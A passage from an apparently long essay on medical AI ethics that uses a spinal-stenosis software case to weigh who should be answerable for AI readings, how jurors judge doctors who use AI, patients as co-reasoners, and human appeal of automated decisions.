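Elish also gives a medical counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its software and manufacturer. The technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already found the fault.

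A missed stenosis would probably come to light slowly too, which might protect the radiologist. But the narrowing would have been visible on the screen when they clicked "approve", and a colleague who later reviews the scan knowing what to look for may find it obvious. This makes the radiologist easier to blame than the technicians were.

Elish's evidence is a handful of accidents and the American press coverage of them. She doesn't claim to show how often operators take undeserved blame or how courts treat them, and in most of her cases the operators did make mistakes. But the cases do show that a responsible human can be named while the real causes go unaddressed. This is a serious objection to a rule that requires only a signature, but a weaker one to answerability itself, because calling the blame misplaced assumes that it could have gone to the right people.

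### What it takes to make answerability fair

Sometimes a person is fairly answerable even though they had no control at the crucial moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a drunk driver, who is responsible because they decided to drink. They also discuss pilots, who should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A senior radiologist who agreed to four seconds per report might be answerable for agreeing, but a trainee who had no say would not be, and whoever set the quota should be questioned instead.

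Responsibility depends on knowledge as well as control. *Meaningful Responsibilisation* proposes that physicians should be responsible only where they have the relevant expertise and where the responsibility belongs to their professional role. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* adds that hospitals shouldn't require a medical review that the physician isn't able to do. But *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that people can be culpable for not knowing what they should have known. A surgeon who never asked what Spine AI leaves out might be an example.

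How much a person must understand about how the software works depends on what it produces. A surgeon who doubts a spinal grade can open the image and judge the width of the canal inside the box the software drew. "The canal is narrow here" is a good reason for a recommendation, however the software arrived at it. A sepsis score comes with no such image, so a clinician may have little to justify a recommendation except the software's record of accuracy. It therefore seems easier and fairer to make a person answerable when they can check the result by other means.

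The person must also be free to disagree. Braun, Hummel and colleagues (2020), in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, ask when clinicians can really decline to use a system or go against its output, given the expectations around it. They think this depends partly on how strong the evidence for the system is, and that clinicians and patients should still weigh the remaining risks together. This freedom also depends on what happens to clinicians who disagree with the machine and turn out to be wrong.

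### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Many legal scholars predicted that doctors would increase their legal risk by following AI advice to depart from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) tested this in an online experiment on how potential jurors judge such cases. Their judgments depended on whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the software, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Doctors who gave standard care after the software had recommended something else were not fully shielded from liability.

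In some countries, court-appointed experts determine liability instead of lay jurors. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial across countries to test whether the American pattern extends to such systems. They find that following the AI's advice can reduce a physician's malpractice liability.

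*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes another experiment, in which Bernstein and colleagues gave potential jurors a hypothetical lawsuit over a radiologist's missed diagnosis. In one version, the radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), half of the participants sided with the patient when AI software had also missed the bleed, and notably more did when the software had found it.

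The researchers also told some participants the software's false omission rate, the share of the scans it clears that do show the disease. When both the software and the radiologist had missed the bleed, knowing this rate reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. Perhaps people reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if software that rarely makes this mistake had missed it.

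That reasoning can go wrong because a weak system can have a low false omission rate when the disease is rare, as in the Hong Kong study. A jury that heard only this figure would overestimate the software's reliability and might excuse a radiologist for missing something most radiologists would have seen.

In a further experiment with mock jurors, published in March 2026, perceived liability depended on how the clinician's workflow incorporated the AI, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A hospital might therefore choose a workflow because it looks better in court, whether or not it catches more errors.

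All these studies used invented cases. Real trials have expert witnesses and opposing lawyers, and many claims never reach a verdict. But doctors may respond to what they expect juries to do, and *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability also influences the hospitals that install AI and the developers who make it.

If the experiments are a fair guide, a radiologist who wrongly overrules the software takes a greater legal risk than one who wrongly goes along with it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to secure answerability through lawsuits, because the radiologist is there to exercise independent judgement but has the same kind of reason to defer to the software as the endocrinologist with the suspicious lump. A surgeon working without a radiologist has that reason too, and might hesitate to dismiss a "severe" grade even after watching the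 patient walk comfortably.

### Who else could answer

Someone can accept that a person must be answerable for the decision and still deny that a human is needed at each step. The surgeon can explain why they recommended an operation, the hospital can explain why it bought the software and for which patients, and the manufacturer can explain how it tested the product. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* holds that the treating clinician is generally responsible, except where the technology has a fault the clinician could not have foreseen or discovered.

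Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, also favour sharing responsibility. So did many radiologists in a survey by the European Society of Radiology, cited in *Radiologist burnout*. Forty-one percent preferred to share legal responsibility for harm from AI with the manufacturer, and another 41 percent expected radiologists to take it. One physician interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* suggested that the company behind a system should be accountable for findings that doctors include in their reports.

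Sharing responsibility can bring back the problem of many hands. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error, and therefore whether the physician or the developer was negligent. A patient could ask the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer and get only a partial answer from each, a problem much like the borrower's in the SCHUFA case.

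The reply works best for false alarms, because the surgeon knows the patient and made the recommendation. It is weaker for a missed stenosis, because the family doctor can say only that the report was normal, and the manufacturer can give an average error rate but knows nothing about the patient. To explain the miss, someone has to open the scan again and say what the software overlooked and whether a human would have seen it. A hospital could name a radiologist to do this when a patient or doctor asks. So answerability seems to require a radiologist whom people can reach and who has the authority to investigate, but it doesn't require a radiologist to approve every report.

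### Duties before anything goes wrong

Explaining an error comes too late for the patient who suffered it. Sand and colleagues therefore distinguish backward-looking responsibility, which covers blame and liability after harm, from forward-looking responsibility, which consists of duties to prevent it. They looked at a list of ten activities that trainee radiologists must master before working unsupervised, and found no mention of the technical skills needed to work with AI. They propose six additions:

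- tell patients how uncertain the software's result is
- judge whether an output is plausible, given the input (a brain scan can't reveal prostate cancer)
- know what data the software uses and how good they are
- notice the decline of one's own skills, and keep practising
- remember that the software looks only for what it was built to find
- monitor its performance over time, in case an update or a hacker changes it.

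They think this knowledge belongs with physicians because patients, even with a right to challenge a diagnosis, are poorly placed to assess the data behind it. Their list would also help close the gap in active responsibility, and it specifies what a clinician must do to "understand" the system. But the list alone could enlarge the crumple zone, because a hospital might teach its radiologists all six duties, give them no time to perform those duties, and then blame them for failing.

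If the radiologist no longer reviews each scan, somebody else has to take on these duties. A surgeon can explain the uncertainty to a patient and remember that nobody has looked for tumours. But surgeons mostly see patients whom the software has flagged, so they are badly placed to notice if it starts missing cases. They also read these scans too rarely to keep up a radiologist's skill.

A radiologist who read a random sample of the scans without seeing the software's grades could do both. Reading 5 percent of Singapore's 67,000 scans a year by hand would take about 560 hours, at the developers' estimate of 10 minutes each. At S$100 an hour, that would cost roughly S$56,000, or a sixth of what the hospitals would save by removing the radiologist from every report. Whether 5 percent is enough depends on how rare the errors are and how quickly the hospitals need to find them.

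## The view that humans must reason with the patient

On another view, the most important human work happens at step seven of the spinal pathway, in the conversation where a result is used to make a decision about one patient. That conversation is the loop, and the patient is part of it. A hospital could lack this loop even if a radiologist audits the software and a surgeon can explain every recommendation, because the surgeon might never ask the patient anything.

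### One forecast, three patients

Suppose software combines a spinal scan with a patient's age and medical record, and forecasts how people like them will do. The numbers here are invented. A year after surgery, 60 in 100 can walk much further than before. With exercises and painkillers, 35 in 100 can. But 10 in 100 of those who have surgery suffer a complication that keeps them in bed for weeks. If nothing else matters, surgery is worthwhile when

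0.25 × benefit of walking further > 0.10 × harm of a complication

A patient should have the operation if a complication would be less than 2.5 times as bad for them as walking further would be good.

The first patient delivers post and will lose his job if he can't walk his round. For him, a complication would be about as bad as walking further would be good, so he should probably have the operation. The second looks after a husband with dementia, who would have to go into a care home if she spent weeks in bed. She thinks that would be four times as bad as her trouble walking now, so she should probably decline. Both patients have the same forecast, which may be perfectly accurate.

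The third patient mentions that she stops walking after 200 metres because she is out of breath, and that her legs feel fine. Spinal surgery won't help her breathing, so the forecast doesn't apply to her, whatever she thinks of complications.

Ordinary shared decision-making covers the first two patients. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) describes it as a professional and a patient going through the sensible alternatives together, discussing the outcomes the patient cares about, and settling on a plan that fits the patient's informed preferences. The third patient has contributed a fact that changes what the software's output means.

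### Patients as "fellow workers"

Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, want clinicians to treat every patient as a possible source of such facts and reasons. They argue that rules call for a human in the loop without saying what kind of reasoning this person should do, and that ethical guidelines for AI list principles to balance, such as autonomy, justice and explicability, without saying how to weigh them. They think both gaps exist because nobody has explained how people should reason together about a particular case.

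The explanation draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who developed ideas from Immanuel Kant. On O'Neill's account, nobody can dictate what counts as a good reason. People start from different standpoints, with no guarantee that they will agree. A claim gains authority by withstanding challenge, much as free citizens reach agreement on a law. People who reason this way are "fellow workers" who listen to one another, try to see the point of what others say and avoid principles that others couldn't accept.

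A surgeon who recommends an operation and gives no reason except that the software graded the narrowing as severe is relying on authority. A surgeon who reasons with the patient would explain why the operation makes sense and accept that the patient's answers could weaken the case for it. Salloch and Eriksen think this goes beyond shared decision-making, in which the clinician helps the patient form and express preferences, because they also want patients to help the clinician think.

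Patients don't need medical knowledge to take part in this reasoning. Salloch and Eriksen quote the physician Jerome Groopman, who wrote that a few focused questions from a patient can protect him from errors in his own thinking. Salloch and Eriksen hope such questions will also reduce automation bias. A surgeon who expects to hear "How do you know?" has a reason to look at the images beforehand. Salloch and Eriksen cite accountability research in which people reasoned more carefully when they knew they would have to give reasons but didn't know what kind.

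Their evidence is mixed, though. They also report that making clinicians more accountable and warning them about automation bias have both done little to reduce it. They expect patients' questions to work better, especially if the screen shows the relevant data beside the recommendation, because the questions create social pressure during the decision. This is plausible, but they cite no trial in which patients' questions led doctors to catch more of a machine's errors.

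Their argument about believing patients seems stronger. Some American software estimates the risk that a patient will misuse opioid painkillers. A doctor may see a high score while the patient, who is in pain, denies any misuse. If the score is wrong and the doctor believes it, the patient goes without pain relief. Philosophers call it epistemic injustice when people get less credit than they deserve as sources of knowledge. Doctors disbelieved patients in pain long before they had software, but a score can make disbelief look objective. A doctor who treats the patient as a fellow worker may still refuse the prescription, but has to hear the patient's explanation and give reasons for rejecting it.

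Patients could also help improve the software. Salloch and Eriksen quote a clinician who tested a decision aid and doubted that patients could grasp "uncertainty". The designers could check that claim by asking patients. Price and Von Raesfeld (2026), in the *Journal of Participatory Medicine*, want development teams to include paid patients and clinicians with real votes.

### Integrating principles

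Salloch and Eriksen also reject the advice to weigh principles against each other. In O'Neill's words, "There is no metric for balancing or trading-off different types of norms." Obtaining excellent consent doesn't make up for a surgeon operating badly. The surgeon has to satisfy both principles. O'Neill compares principles to equations, which often have a solution only once there are enough of them to narrow down the possibilities.

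Salloch and Eriksen's main example is explanation. Some researchers have concluded that patients care less about explanations of AI in health care than professionals often assume, especially when they could have greater accuracy instead. Salloch and Eriksen reply that what counts as an explanation depends on the listener. An engineer may want to know how the network reached its result, while a patient may only need to hear that experts labelled the scans used in training, or that the designers made the software err towards false alarms. On this account, explanation is just as important, but a much simpler one will do, and clinicians have to ask patients which kind they need.

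This works well when the principles are compatible. Suppose a hospital has to choose between Spine AI, which draws boxes on the images, and a more accurate program that produces only grades. If patients want no more explanation than a surgeon's account of the grade, the hospital loses little by choosing the more accurate program. But if they want to see where the narrowing is, the hospital has to give up either some accuracy or the explanation patients want. Salloch and Eriksen accept that some conflicts have no complete solution, and propose that bodies including patients' representatives decide such questions for the whole institution. Those bodies would still have to make a trade-off, but they would know more about what patients would lose.

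### The car mechanic

The *American Journal of Bioethics* printed the article with seventeen commentaries. *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making* (Holm and Ploug, 2024) may be the sharpest criticism. It compares the doctor to a car mechanic who uses an electronic diagnostic system. The mechanic knows far more about gearboxes than the car's owner, and does the owner no injustice by giving a very simple explanation. The mechanic would be wrong to refuse an explanation or dismiss a polite challenge. But the owner may also leave the car in the morning, collect it in the evening and rely on the mechanic's skill.

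Holm and Ploug conclude that patients should be able to get an explanation and contest a decision, but that neither ability creates a duty to reason together. They think doctors should be open to joint reasoning whenever a patient wants it, and that patients have no obligation to take part. They add that the case for joint reasoning doesn't depend on AI. If a patient's questions improve a doctor's thinking, they do so whether the doctor relies on software, a textbook or habit.

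Both points seem right. The second removes a reason to treat AI as special, but the recommendation still holds. AI could still make the conversation more urgent if it gave doctors more results that they hadn't worked out for themselves.

The car repair analogy fits reading a scan better than choosing a treatment. Hardly any patients want to discuss how to measure the spinal canal, just as few owners want to discuss a synchromesh ring. But nearly all owners want the same thing, a car that goes into reverse, while the postal worker and the carer want different things from the same operation. Patients can also report what happens when they walk, stand or sit, although owners can also describe a noise.

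Holm and Ploug end by observing that it is often the clinician who needs someone to reason with. Surgeons rely on reports from people they can't easily reach. A surgeon who doubts a radiologist's report can try to call the radiologist, but if the hospital has removed the radiologist, there is no author to call. The surgeon can look at the image and discuss it with the patient, but neither can ask why the report leaves out an opening. If the hospital has named a radiologist to investigate errors, that person could also take the surgeon's call.

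Other commentators ask who can take part. Rosalind McDougall questions whether the role of fellow worker suits all patients. Kristin Kostick Quenet and Syed Shahzeb Ayaz discuss the limits of patients' capacity to reason, and Jared Smith, Ben Lang and Meghan Hurley consider critical care, where some patients can't speak. Salloch and Eriksen had anticipated part of this worry, saying that the form of co-reasoning should vary with the patient and the treatment, and that a patient who takes part doesn't become liable for the result.

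Many patients don't see themselves as partners. In interviews for *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (2025), several said they would follow their doctor's instructions on AI. Some were surprised or overwhelmed when the interviewers asked for their ideas. Participants in *AI in Neurological Health Care* (2026) were more hopeful. Some spoke of a "partnership" with their consultant and thought AI might help them bring better information to appointments, though they knew the consultant held more power.

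People who have never had a say may not expect one, so the passive patients are not a clear counterexample. But they might also have meant what they said. A clinician can respect both possibilities by inviting questions and accepting it when a patient has none. Salloch's institute later took a similar position on idw, a German science news service, recommending that patients be able to ask how AI works and why their doctors are using it.

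Herrmann (2024), in *What are patients doing in the loop?*, applies the idea of fellow workers to patients' everyday use of medical AI. A person with asthma whose phone warns of an attack has to interpret the warning at home, perhaps at night, so the patient is the first human in this loop and may be the only one. *Patient and public involvement workshop to shape artificial intelligence-supported connected asthma self-management* (2024) reports that people with asthma were willing to trust such support if clinicians checked the AI's decisions and were available for advice.

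### How algorithms change what a diagnosis is

The comparison with a mechanic assumes that a diagnosis is a fact about the body that the expert discovers. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* (de Boer and Kudina, 2022) argues that software can change what people count as a diagnosis. It distinguishes a technology's "hard impacts", such as a change in the rate of misdiagnosis, from its "soft impacts" on responsibilities, relationships and standards of good care. Soft impacts are difficult to measure, so debates about safety tend to leave them out.

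Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments. IBM trained it on data from one New York hospital whose patients were generally affluent. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that its suggestions followed American prescribing habits, while their own patients often took lower doses to limit the side effects. Deciding how much discomfort to accept for a stronger effect is a judgement like the carer's. Watson's designers had in effect built in one hospital's answer, which then appeared in Taiwan as medical knowledge.

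De Boer and Kudina worry that doctors who come to regard such systems as objective will lose the confidence to disagree. In a related paper, *Co-designing diagnosis*, Kudina and de Boer argue that trying to remove bias from these systems distracts from the fact that medical decisions involve interpretation, in which prior assumptions can be useful. A surgeon who has seen how a patient gets up from a chair brings expectations to the scan that may help identify which narrowing matters.

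Something similar could happen to the diagnosis of spinal stenosis. Some people with a narrow spinal canal have no discomfort, so the diagnosis has depended on symptoms as well as images. If a clinic starts to treat the software's grade as the diagnosis, a person who feels well may be diagnosed with a disease. MRI created this risk before anyone used AI to read the scans. But a quick, definite grade on every report could increase it, and testing the grades' accuracy wouldn't detect the change. De Boer and Kudina offer concepts and anticipate concerns, but they don't measure how often this happens.

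### Dignity

Some writers think that an automated decision about something important is degrading even when it is correct. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave warned in 2001 that people's "data shadows" might usurp the authority of the people themselves. In medicine, this would mean treating the patient as a set of measurements for others to act on.

The strong version of this argument is that a human decision-maker is respectful simply because they are human. Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, described this idea in 2013 and rejected it as "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". His doubt seems reasonable for tests, since machines already count blood cells and patients don't seem to feel insulted. A radiologist who has never met the patient also works from a data shadow. Human decision-makers can be disrespectful too. For example, a surgeon can look at the screen throughout an appointment and never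 at the patient.

A weaker version holds that people should be able to give their own account of themselves before someone makes a serious decision about them. The carer could reasonably complain if a surgeon booked her operation without asking about her life at home, even if she would have agreed to it. This version requires somebody to listen at step seven but allows software at steps three and four. It also explains part of the objection to opioid scores, because a patient who can't respond to the score loses any say in how others see them.

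### A decider who could be in your place

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a co-author of *Strange Loops*, and Stephen Henderson offered a different reason for human judgement in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They think the case for humans as error-catchers will weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that doesn't depend on accuracy. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should also be vulnerable to the effects of such decisions. Jurors who convict a defendant, for example, know that they could one day stand trial themselves. Because a machine can't stand trial, they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges only when it also has robot defendants.

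Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on equality between citizens when some of them exercise public power over others. A defendant has to accept the verdict, whereas the carer can reject the surgeon's advice and never come back. When the patient makes the final choice, it matters much less that a surgeon can develop stenosis and Spine AI can't.

Medicine doesn't require that clinicians could one day be in their patient's position. Male obstetricians are allowed to practise even though they will never give birth. A surgeon who has had back pain may understand a patient with back pain better, but that insight can also come from listening to many patients.

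The argument for juries applies best to medicine where doctors exercise power that a patient can't refuse. Psychiatrists can detain people in hospital, and committees decide who gets a scarce organ. These decisions resemble verdicts, so someone who accepts the argument has reason to want a human involved in them even if software predicts danger or survival more accurately. A spinal grade comes closer to a verdict when it determines who gets an appointment with a surgeon. But then the argument naturally applies to the rule for allocating appointments, not to the reading of each scan. People who might one day need an appointment can set that rule.

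### Trust and reliance

In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be annoyed if it fails to ring, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. Trust is an attitude towards someone who can make a commitment and let another person down. Hatherley fears that if patients have to rely on AI for medical decisions, relationships in the clinic will lose trust.

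This view makes sense if the software replaces the person who has a relationship with the patient, but in the spinal pathway it replaces someone most patients never meet. Patients already rely on laboratory machines because they trust the doctor or hospital that chose them, and they could rely on Spine AI for the same reason. That trust might be less secure, though, since the surgeon can vouch for the software only by knowing its record.

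Trust is also a poor goal in itself. Salloch and Eriksen write that a simple explanation may be enough if it establishes trust, which they call the "success condition" of explanations to patients. Holm and Ploug object that a doctor could then succeed by mentioning the features of a system that reassure patients and hiding those that worry them. That would make the doctor untrustworthy. The postal worker ought to be told that nobody has checked his scan for tumours, even though he may well trust his surgeon less afterwards.

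Trusting people also carries risks, because they can have a financial interest in the decision. Holm and Ploug remark that car owners who doubt a repair usually suspect the mechanic's interest in being paid rather than the mechanic's knowledge. A surgeon who earns more by operating has a similar interest. Software earns nothing from the operation, though its maker might. A patient could therefore reasonably want software to produce the grade and a trustworthy person to interpret it.

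### A right to refuse

Ploug and Holm think patients should be able to refuse AI altogether. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), they give three reasons. Physicians help patients form their preferences and act on them, and a patient may not want a machine to take over part of that role. AI systems can be biased and opaque. And a patient may have rational concerns about AI's effects on health care and society.

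The argument about physicians applies mainly to planning treatment, because a grade doesn't help the carer work out what she wants. Bias and opacity matter at the reading step too, especially for patients unlike those in the training data. The concern about society is the most unusual because it would let a patient refuse software that is better for them personally. Medicine already accepts such refusals, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood.

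A right to refuse AI would cost a wealthy hospital little. If 5 percent of Singapore's patients asked for a radiologist's reading instead, those readings would cost roughly S$56,000 a year, the same as the audit of a random 5 percent. Those readings couldn't replace the audit, because patients who refuse AI may differ from those who accept it.

The right is harder to honour where radiologists are scarce. A clinic that sends one patient's scan to a distant radiologist may delay the reading of another patient's, and where there is no radiologist at all, a patient who refuses the software gets no diagnosis. Even so, the right at least requires the hospital to tell patients that software reads their scans, because otherwise they can't refuse it.

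### Would patients rather have accuracy?

Muyskens and colleagues doubted that patients would miss a radiologist they never meet, or would value humane treatment above quick and effective treatment. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reports that AI systems alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, which makes the second doubt more pressing. Commenting on Salloch and Eriksen, Danton Char and Michael Abràmoff, who led the IDx-DR eye trial, ask what to do with physicians when patients do better under an autonomous system.

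A defender of co-reasoning can accept most of this. Removing the radiologist takes nothing from the conversation unless the surgeon needed the radiologist's help to explain the scan. The surgeon and patient can still discuss what to do about an accurate result. Accuracy and co-reasoning conflict only if the software also recommends the treatment and doctors who discuss the recommendation with patients make it worse on average. Even then, whether it is worse depends on the measure. If the measure is how many patients end up walking further, the carer's refusal counts as a failure, although it was right for her.

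Experiments suggest that people want both accurate care and attention to what is unique about them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were less willing to use automated care than human care even when the two were equally accurate. They attributed this to a fear that a machine would overlook what is unique about each patient. Critics replied that in some of the same experiments, people preferred AI when it was more accurate than the human. So the reluctance seems to be real, but greater accuracy can outweigh it.

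For *Population preferences for performance and explainability of artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ploug, Holm and two colleagues had about 1,000 Danes choose between descriptions of AI systems. A physician's final responsibility for treatment carried nearly half the weight in their choices, and an explanation carried about a quarter. In such surveys, though, a feature's weight depends on how much it varies between the options, so a wider range of accuracies might have given accuracy more weight.

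In more recent interviews, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), participants, most of whom had chronic diseases, expected AI to be efficient and make care safer, but feared impersonal treatment and staff who rely on it too much. They thought nothing could replace personal conversation and an understanding of emotions, and most held physicians responsible for decisions that result from AI. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a review of earlier research, notes that patients may expect a physician to compare the AI's output with their own judgement and relate it to the patient's concerns.

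People's behavior can differ from their stated preferences. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes a pilot in Northern Ontario that offered 202 people autonomous eye screening during a visit to their family doctor. The screening worked for 93.6 percent of them, and they rated the convenience of same-visit screening 4.8 out of 5 on average. The arrangement spared them a trip and left them with a doctor to talk to. The result fits the idea that patients will give up the specialist who reads the image more readily than the person who discusses it with them.

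### When the machine sounds kinder

If patients want a human for empathy, machines may be competing there too. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on a public internet forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who didn't know which answers were which rated 45 percent of the chatbot's as empathetic or very empathetic, but only 5 percent of the physicians'. But the chatbot's answers were about four times as long, and the physicians were volunteers writing to strangers.

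Most later studies had the same result. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 of them in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, and in 13 the AI was rated more empathetic. But the studies compared text, and the raters were often not the patients concerned. The studies measured how caring an answer seems, but not a doctor's tone of voice or whether the doctor remembers the patient next month.

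People also judge medical advice by who they think wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), participants rated identical advice as less empathetic and less reliable if they thought AI had helped to write it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern outside medicine, in nine studies with more than 6,000 people. Participants also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. People may therefore like a machine's words best and still want them to come from a person, perhaps because a person has to give something up to pay attention to them.

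Chatbots can also contribute to the reasoning itself. MedCity News' *Healthcare and AI Are in Need of Relationship Counseling* (2026) recounts a newspaper report about a woman with a chronic cough and internal bleeding. After several specialists failed to find the cause, her daughter consulted ChatGPT, which asked whether her mother was taking a blood pressure drug known to cause such symptoms. Changing the medication improved the mother's condition. One story can't show how often this happens, or how often a chatbot leads a family to suspect the wrong cause. But with the chatbot's help, the daughter brought the doctors a question they hadn't asked, which is what Salloch and Eriksen hope patients will do.

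This challenges the claim that a *human* must reason with the patient. A chatbot could ask the carer about her husband and the third patient about her breathing, and it might be more patient than a surgeon with ten minutes. But under the present arrangement it can't commit the hospital to a plan, change the operation because of what it hears, or see a patient through a complication. The patient needs to reason with whoever has those powers. A chatbot would help if it prepared both sides for that conversation, but if it replaced the conversation, the patient's reasons wouldn't reach anyone who could act on them.

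### How far preference settles the question

Patients' preferences are good evidence about some things. If patients don't care who measures the canal, it is hard to argue that a machine wrongs them by doing it. A patient's wishes should also usually decide how much they discuss. A patient who wants the surgeon to choose has made a decision, and a lecture on risk scores would not respect it.

But a survey can't settle what a hospital owes its patients. People's answers depend on the wording of the question, their experience of the technology and what they think they can get. Even if most patients prefer speed, they can't waive a conversation on behalf of those who need one. Patients' approval doesn't make human involvement worthwhile either, since they may feel reassured by a radiologist who has four seconds for each report. And a patient may not know in advance that she has something to add.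 If nine in ten patients were happy to accept a forecast without discussion, the woman who gets out of breath might be among them, and she would have an operation that couldn't help her.

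## The view that humans should hear appeals and supervise the system

A hospital that can't offer every patient a long conversation could still offer one to anyone who objects to a decision. Software would handle the routine cases, leaving clinicians to spend their time on the disputed ones. Other writers would rather have people monitor the software over thousands of cases and change or withdraw it if it performs badly. Under either proposal, most patients' results would take effect before anyone looked at them.

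### A human on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose a "human on appeal". Software makes the decision, and a person reviews it only if the patient, a relative, the patient's doctor, an insurer or anyone else affected asks. In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer is a switch, but it stays off until someone outside the process requests a review.

They give six reasons for preferring this to a human who validates every decision:

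1. It costs less, because most people won't appeal, so a few scarce experts can cover a great many decisions.
2. People who appeal may point to facts that the software ignores, and its developers can then add them.
3. Appeals give people a voice and some control, and people who feel they have no control tend to avoid algorithms.
4. A human who takes part from the start can make decisions worse, since human judges are less reliable than algorithms and may take biased information into account.
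5. A reviewer can consider moral questions with some care, so nobody has to try to automate morality.
6. A reviewer can correct mistakes and allow for unusual circumstances without looking at every case.

Their example of an unusual circumstance comes from ranking patients who are waiting for a kidney. An algorithm may be right to count the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the rest of the United States that organs take unusually long to arrive, and a reviewer might decide that this justifies a different result. Psychologists call such facts "broken-leg cues", after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema when the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include them.

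Hawaii is a slightly odd example of a rare fact, since it will matter for later patients too. After one successful appeal, it would make sense to change the formula so that they don't have to appeal. Cohen and colleagues think appeals are especially useful for decisions about scarce resources such as organs, ventilators and hospital beds, because people may see those decisions as unfair. But if a kidney goes to the patient in Hawaii, someone else on the list doesn't get it, and unlike the other side in a court case, that person probably never hears of the appeal and can't answer it.

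Software can rank embryos from microscope images to help a fertility specialist choose which to implant. A young couple with enough money might let the software decide, because they can start another cycle of treatment if it rejects every embryo. An older woman with few eggs left may never have a child if she accepts the rejection, so she has a strong reason to want an embryologist to check it. Whether the software is acceptable without a human therefore depends on the patient, and a right of appeal lets each patient choose whether to ask for one. The appeal has to come before the clinic discards the embryos.

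The fourth reason fits awkwardly with the others, because if people make first decisions worse, they may make appeals worse too. Cohen and colleagues partly address this by limiting what a reviewer may reconsider.

### Rules borrowed from the courts

American appeal courts decide pure questions of law afresh, because they are better placed than trial judges to settle them. They overturn a trial judge's finding about who was lying only for "clear error", because the trial judge watched the witnesses. Cohen and colleagues would divide work between humans and software in the same way. Software may be better than people at identifying which spots on an X-ray need a closer look, so a human reviewer should overrule it only when it has clearly gone wrong. If the complaint is that the software is unfair or measures the wrong thing, the reviewer should decide the question afresh.

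A patient who thinks Spine AI has graded her scan too low would therefore get a limited review, and a borderline grade would probably stand. She would get a full review if she objected instead to the hospital's rule of refusing surgical appointments to everyone below a certain grade, however badly they walk. This seems right where the software is more accurate, but someone has to establish that first.

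The courts are also a model for who should hear appeals. Patent appeals in the United States go to a single specialised court, whose judges tend to know more science than other appeal judges. A hospital could send every dispute about one kind of software to one team, whose decisions would become precedents, much as research ethics boards learn from the studies they have already reviewed. If many hospitals use the same software, an outside body similar to a financial auditor could hear all the appeals. Cohen and colleagues note that this raises questions about liability and sharing patients' data, and suggest a shared template for appeals as a compromise.

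The hardest choice is how easy it should be to appeal. If a human automatically reviews every decision, the hospital loses much of the benefit of automation. To limit appeals, a hospital could let its reviewers choose which ones to hear, as the US Supreme Court mostly does, charge a fee, or penalise frivolous appeals. If the worry is that only wealthy or confident patients will appeal, it could provide free assistants, modelled on public defenders, or even pay patients who win. Cohen and colleagues say the right choice depends on the circumstances, and that there is little direct evidence comparing the different ways of involving humans. For medical decisions, a fee looks like a mistake because it deters the patients who can least afford it, even when their case is strong.

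### What a patient has to know

European law already provides for something like an appeal. When Article 22 of the GDPR permits an automated decision, it generally requires safeguards that let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* points out that asking for human intervention isn't the same as asking for a different result, and that nobody has a duty to act on the patient's point of view. A hospital could therefore presumably provide human intervention without changing the result.

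Ploug and Holm (2020) say in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* that a bare right to contest is empty, because saying "I disagree" doesn't help a patient much. They list thirteen things, in four groups, that a patient must be able to find out. The table gives examples from the spinal pathway, assuming that no radiologist reviews the scan.

| What the patient may contest | What the patient must be able to find out | Spinal example |
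|---|---|---|
| The use of their data | What types of data the software used, and where they came from | It used the MRI images but not the referral letter |
| Possible bias | What data the developers trained it on, who labelled them, and what tests for bias they did | The developers left out people with scoliosis |
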